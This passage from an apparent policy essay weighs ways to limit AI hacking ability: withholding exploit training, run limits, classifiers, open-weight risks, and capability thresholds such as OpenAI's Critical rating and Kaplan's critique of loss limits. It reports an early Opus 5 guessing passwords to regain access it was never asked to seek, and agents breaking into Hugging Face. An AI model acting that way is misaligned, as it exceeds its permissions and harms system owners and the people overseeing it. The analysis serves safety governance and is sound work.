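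The case for withholding cyber training is that the skill it holds back may matter most. Opus 5 falls behind Mythos 5 mainly in exploit development, and a long attack usually fails if the agent can't do one essential step. If a model finds a browser flaw but can't exploit it, a defender can still repair the flaw, but an attacker can do little with it. If withholding practice keeps exploit development unreliable, it does more good than its effect on benchmark scores suggests.

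This argument is strongest for well-defended targets such as browsers, which have few easy ways in, so an attacker needs a new exploit. On small, weakly defended networks, where UK AISI found Opus 5 and Mythos 5 similarly capable, withholding exploit practice from models would leave most of the danger in place.

Withholding the ability to write exploits also hurts defenders, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and helps them decide what to repair first. Anthropic handles this by offering Mythos to vetted defenders, but that requires training a model with the dangerous skill and protecting it from theft and misuse.

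### The cost of limiting persistence

Limits on persistence would reduce the part of the gain in hacking ability that comes from general persistence, but they would also restrict every legitimate user's long tasks. According to Anthropic, the payments company Stripe had Fable 5 migrate a program of 50 million lines in one day, work that would have taken a team more than two months. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time to solve UK AISI's Zero Energy cyber range was 15.4 hours. A 12-hour limit on runs would have stopped most of those attacks, but also Stripe's migration.

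A fixed time limit also becomes less useful as models get faster. GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours for the same range, so a 24-hour limit would have stopped most of its runs but not most of its successor's. The attack on the Argentine healthcare organisation took 90 minutes, and a limit short enough to stop it would be far too short for programmers to tolerate.

Stopping suspicious runs is more targeted than stopping long ones, but it still interrupts legitimate work. OpenAI warns that its safeguards may slow or stop tasks with no obvious link to security, including those in which an agent runs for a long time. Users of ChatGPT and Codex may be able to review a paused action and continue, but if a business connects to the model through its own software, the task stops.

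A developer can instead train a model to keep working at its task without trying to get past restrictions. An agent doing ordinary work can otherwise start trying to bypass them. During internal use, an early version of Opus 5 that had been accidentally logged out of a service tried to get back in by guessing common passwords, though nobody had asked it to hack anything. In OpenAI's tests, Astra never tried to circumvent an automatic reviewer that had rejected one of its actions. This kind of training takes little away from legitimate users, because they rarely want an agent to ignore a refusal. It offers less protection when the user is the attacker and presents the whole attack as authorised.

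### Why ordinary tools are harder to police

Requests to write exploits, for example to turn a memory error into control of a program, are recognisably about security throughout, and relatively few people make them. Classifiers can therefore block them with little effect on everyone else.

An agent that attacks with ordinary tools does much of what an administrator does, such as logging in to machines, listing accounts, reading settings and copying files. Anthropic classes general IT administration as benign, moving from machine to machine during an attack as high-risk, and using a system's own built-in tools to avoid detection as prohibited. The same command can fall into any of these categories, depending on whether the machine's owner gave permission, which the text of the conversation may not reveal.

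Attacks are also rare compared with honest administration, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. If one in 10,000 administration sessions is an attack, a classifier that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest sessions would, in a million sessions, catch 99 attacks and flag about 10,000 honest ones. Only about 1% of its alarms would be real.

If one in 20 requests to write an exploit is malicious, a classifier with the same accuracy would be right in about 84% of its alarms. These numbers are invented, and the classifier for administration would probably be less accurate than assumed here, because that work is so ambiguous.

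Safeguards on use are therefore best at blocking exploit development, where withholding training may also help. They are less effective against persistent attacks that use ordinary tools, the kind investigators have mostly seen. Vetted access helps developers distinguish declared security work from attacks, but they can hardly vet everyone who administers a server.

### What remains for open-weight models

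Once people can run a model on their own computers, its developer can't monitor them, limit their runs or withdraw access. A company that hosts an open-weight model can still add classifiers and keep records, but these safeguards don't cover private copies.

A developer can't reverse the release of an open model, so most of what it can do has to happen beforehand. It can filter the training text and leave out hacking practice. The filtering experiments on biology suggest that missing knowledge can be slow to restore, though none of them tested hacking. The developer can also estimate the worst case by giving the model extra hacking training, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and keep the model closed if the result is too dangerous.

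Leaving exploit practice out of training might be especially useful, because exploit technique seems to be what Kimi K3 lacked. But the benefit would last only until another developer released a model with that skill.

Capable open-weight models also make safeguards on closed models less effective. When Anthropic investigated the Amazon researchers' findings, it confirmed that several weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Even if Fable 5 had been blocked from finding them, an attacker could have used one of those models instead. Anthropic's policy focuses on flaws that other widely available models can't find, so the case for blocking a given search weakens as open-weight models improve.

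### Hardening the target

Patching and hardening work against any attacker, whatever model they use and however it acquired its ability. They matter more as open-weight models improve, and Anthropic expects cheap, fast models with powerful hacking ability soon. The NCSC judged that standard security practice would have prevented nearly all the recent AI-assisted attacks, which suggests that much of this protection needs no new technology.

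The difficulty is patching quickly enough. CyberScoop reports that Claude Security, then running on Opus 4.8, helped patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. It also cites a joint report by three security organisations that concluded defenders are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term, because attackers can use AI to exploit flaws faster than organisations can patch them. In October, Anthropic said Project Glasswing had uncovered many vulnerabilities but had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The company began offering free scans to open-source projects and help to defenders of power grids and water systems.

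Patching old flaws and replacing reused passwords remove the easy routes that a persistent agent would eventually find. Barriers inside a program, such as the V8 sandbox, take more exploit skill to get past. People who watch for intruders and respond to alarms make persistence less useful, because each failed attempt may get the attacker expelled.

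## What should trigger a threshold

Safeguards take time to build, so a developer needs a trigger that fires before a model becomes dangerous. If hacking ability rises mainly through general training, a developer that tests for it only after training a model specifically to hack will detect the increase too late. OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows a trigger in practice.

### The Critical rating and the Astra pauses

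OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which safeguards the company's models need, based on their abilities. It has two thresholds for hacking, High and Critical. OpenAI must protect a model that reaches High against misuse before releasing it. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI's policy is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

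A model can reach Critical either by carrying out whole attacks or by developing zero-day exploits, which use flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

| Route to Critical | Words that test skill | Words that test autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits | "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in "hardened" systems | "without human intervention" |
| Whole attacks | "novel strategies" against "hardened targets" | "end-to-end", "given only a high level desired goal" |

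The exploit route depends more on skill and the attack route more on autonomy, but each requires both. A persistent model that knew only common techniques would fail against hardened targets, and a model that wrote excellent exploits but needed a person to correct its course would not be autonomous enough. The definition also leaves much to judgement, since OpenAI doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or how well defended a "hardened" system must be.

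OpenAI has a separate category close to persistence, called Long-range Autonomy, which covers the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. But it is only a research category, with no threshold of its own. If general training makes a model much more persistent before its hacking scores rise, this category doesn't require OpenAI to add safeguards.

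OpenAI paused work on Astra for two reasons. One was an incident rather than a test score. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI then stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring. The pause covered some of Astra's training, although Astra had no part in the break-in.

The other pause came from testing. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. It paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, but other work could continue.

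OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. It had acted 25 days earlier, as soon as it couldn't rule Critical out, instead of waiting for confirmation. It had also held back larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra, and restarted the main one on 28 August.

OpenAI based the confirmation mainly on the exploit route, citing Astra's results in exploit development and its attacks on a hardened browser and operating system. It concluded that Astra could exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step", a slightly weaker condition than "without human intervention". OpenAI released Astra later that month. The framework allows release if safeguards reduce the risk enough, and OpenAI judged that they did. It planned to give advanced hacking access to a small group of testers first, then to more defenders through a programme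 called Daybreak Blue.

OpenAI was still partly unprepared for the threshold. In 2025 the company had expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August, eleven days after the first announcement, that the framework rewrite was still in progress. The new monitoring also added computing overhead, which Constantin (2026) put at about 20% in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

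### Hacking and autonomy in other frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no threshold for hacking. Its four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Autonomy is part of the misalignment threshold, which applies to widely trusted systems with at least a moderate capacity to pursue goals on their own.

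Anthropic deals with hacking in other documents. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, published to comply with a California law, covers cyber offence, sabotage and loss of control, and sorts models into tiers. Its June proposal for regulation (Anthropic, 2026) also lists offensive cyber operations and loss of control as separate risks.

Anthropic's main policy leaves out hacking, which affects when the company has to publish a new risk analysis. It issues a Risk Report every three to six months, and publishes an extra analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose biological, misalignment or research risks it has already analysed. A model that had improved only at hacking might not trigger this extra analysis, although Anthropic publishes hacking results in its system cards.

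Anthropic also commits to less than it once did when a model crosses a threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, it has treated the strictest measures as recommendations for the whole industry. It argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of AI development.

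*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve company policies, including Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Version 3.0 of the framework sets a threshold for hacking based on how much a model adds to the expected harm from high-impact attacks, so an increase in harm counts whether it comes from skill or persistence. Google DeepMind deals with automated AI research and misalignment separately.

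The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, separates cyber skill from general persistence the most. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter must assess four risks, including cyber offence and loss of control. The Code also has a longer list of abilities that can create risk, with separate entries for offensive hacking, autonomous operation and long-term planning. But each developer decides what level of these abilities is unacceptable.

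### Kaplan's objection to a limit on loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a very general trigger, based on pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. If the model typically gives probability *p* to the token that comes next, its loss is −ln *p*, so a lower loss means better prediction.

*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (a typical probability of 37%) and about 0.76 when its models began solving open mathematical problems (47%). *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as expecting "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.7 (about 50%). Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based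 on loss and other measurements, that they would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal but pointed out that pretraining loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. That is the stage in which developers do most of their long-horizon agentic training, so a trigger based on loss would miss much of the growth in persistence. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some of his figures:

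| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's general capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A trigger based on loss would have shown no change between GPT-4o and o1, although the index rose by 15.5 points. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable.

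Kaplan also objected that developers can change their loss by rearranging the training or the format of the test. He added that a limit on loss would encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks "may be a more dangerous path". If persistence causes much of the rise in hacking scores, a limit on loss could speed up that rise.

Losses are also hard to compare between companies, because each company tests on its own code. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens. Suppose two models each give the right word a probability of 25%, but one treats the word as a single token and the other splits it into two. The first model's loss is −ln 0.25 = 1.39, while the second's average loss per token is 0.69, although it predicts the word no better.

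Kaplan instead proposes tracking general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. His main concern is AI that improves itself without human oversight, so none of these measures is a hacking score. He also wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a limit on loss would do some good, though less than other ways of slowing development (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

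### Four possible triggers

A trigger can require a developer to retest a model or add safeguards. The table shows how four kinds of trigger could go wrong, depending on what drives the rise in hacking ability.

| Trigger | If the cause is mostly general | If the cause is mostly specific to hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking score | Too late, if tests follow only a calendar or hacking training | Usually on time, if the developer tests after hacking training |
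| General capability score | Often on time, but too often after gains that don't help hacking | Too late, or never |
| New round of agentic training | On time, but too often if every small run counts | Too often after harmless runs, and too late if hacking practice doesn't count |
| Change after release | Too late, if customers' own budgets and scaffolds don't count | Too often after budget increases, since more tokens rarely supply missing technique |

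Hacking scores can rise sharply between scheduled tests. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag test in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. A developer that tested every six months could have missed the whole rise. OpenAI noted that its models could now work longer on their own, which suggests that part of the rise came from general persistence.

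OpenAI responded by planning as though every new model could reach High. This makes a late response less likely, but OpenAI may prepare safeguards for some models that don't need them.

A general capability score is convenient because a developer may already have one. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the statistical method behind Anthropic's index can estimate a model's score from any subset of the benchmarks, so a developer could check the index frequently and run expensive hacking tests only when it rises. But the choice of index matters, because a trigger based on the Artificial Analysis index would probably have missed Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical but which barely beat GPT-5.6 Sol on that index.

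Training events give earlier warning, because the developer can test the model before releasing it. From October 2024, Anthropic required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements from later training. In an example from its current policy, effective compute grows ninefold a year. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes ln 4 / ln 9 = 0.63 years, or about seven and a half months, so the six-month rule would apply first.

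Anthropic previously tested every three months instead of every six, but found that this forced its teams to keep testing when they could have been improving their methods. Testing after every round of agentic training could cause the same problem. A workable rule might require testing only after rounds that use more than a set amount of computing power, and after any deliberate hacking practice. Outsiders would need a way to check that the developer was following the rule. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company divides its computing power, which could help if they showed how much went to each stage of training.

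A developer can also act before training a model. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Anthropic delayed training its newest model by at least six weeks to make sure the model would meet safety standards. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes how Anthropic decided in November that it had reached its threshold for automated AI research because of what it expected from future models, not what it had seen in current ones. A forecast gives the most time to prepare, but it is also the easiest trigger to get wrong.

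A model's hacking ability can grow after release even if the model itself doesn't change. OpenAI reassesses a model after significantly changing how people can use it, such as by releasing the weights or adding a major feature. That rule doesn't clearly cover a customer who builds a better scaffold or pays for a larger token budget, yet larger budgets greatly lengthened the best models' time horizons in UK AISI's estimates. OpenAI partly allows for this by treating any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

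If a model fails mainly because it lacks an exploit technique, a scaffold with new hacking tools or instructions is a better reason to retest it than a larger budget is, because the scaffold might supply the missing knowledge.

### An upgrade between two tests

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer tests its model every January and July on a 20-step attack, and must add safeguards if the model completes the attack at least half the time. In January the model gets each step right 94% of the time, so it completes about 29% of attempts (0.94²⁰).

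In March the developer trains the model on long office tasks, with no security material, and releases it as a routine update. The model now catches more of its own mistakes and gets each step right 97% of the time. It completes 54% of attempts (0.97²⁰), so it has crossed the threshold, but nobody has tested it. In May the developer releases a better scaffold, which raises the success rate to 98% per step and 67% for the whole attack.

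| Trigger | When the developer tests for hacking | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled hacking test | July | 4 months |
| Rise of 5 points in a general index (the update adds 2) | Not until the July test | 4 months |
| New round of agentic training | March, before release | None |
| New scaffold after release | May | 2 months |

Lowering the index trigger to 2 points would catch the update, but it would also require a hacking test after every gain of that size from better mathematics or medicine. The type of hacking test also matters, because a test of single steps would show an improvement from 94% to 97%, which a developer could easily dismiss.

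Now suppose the model's weakness in January was one missing skill. It got each of 19 steps right 97% of the time, but the remaining step required an exploit it could write only half the time. It would complete 0.97¹⁹ × 0.5 = 28% of attempts. If the March training was exploit practice and raised that step to 97%, the model would again complete 54%. The general index might not move. A trigger that covered only long agentic tasks would also miss the change if the exploit exercises were short.

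### The case for relying on hacking scores alone

The main argument for using hacking scores alone is that victims suffer the same harm whichever kind of training made the attacks possible. In both versions of the example, the model completes 54% of its attacks. Hacking scores come closest to measuring the harm itself, so a regulator doesn't need to know what caused a rise before requiring safeguards.

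This also means the decision doesn't depend on disputes that outsiders can't settle, such as how Mythos Preview learned to hack. If it did, a developer could avoid safeguards by describing its training favourably. General triggers also burden developers whose models have improved only at harmless work.

However, a hacking score measures only what the model could do on a particular test on the day it took the test. A new round of training or a better scaffold can make the score out of date, as in the example. The test may also become too easy, as the original ExploitBench did for Astra.

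Both problems concern when and how to test, so they don't justify basing safeguards on general capability. A better rule would use hacking scores to decide which safeguards a model needs, and the other three triggers to decide when to retest its hacking ability. OpenAI already has suitable tests. It runs quick automated evaluations on every model its framework covers, and can follow them with a deeper investigation by experts.

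Anthropic made a similar change for autonomy in October 2024. Until then, a model that could survive and copy itself without human help would automatically have needed stronger safeguards. Anthropic turned that threshold into a checkpoint. Reaching it called for more testing and faster preparation of safeguards, but didn't automatically require them to be in place. Persistence could be a checkpoint too. A large gain on long office tasks would require a new hacking test before release, and the result would determine the safeguards.
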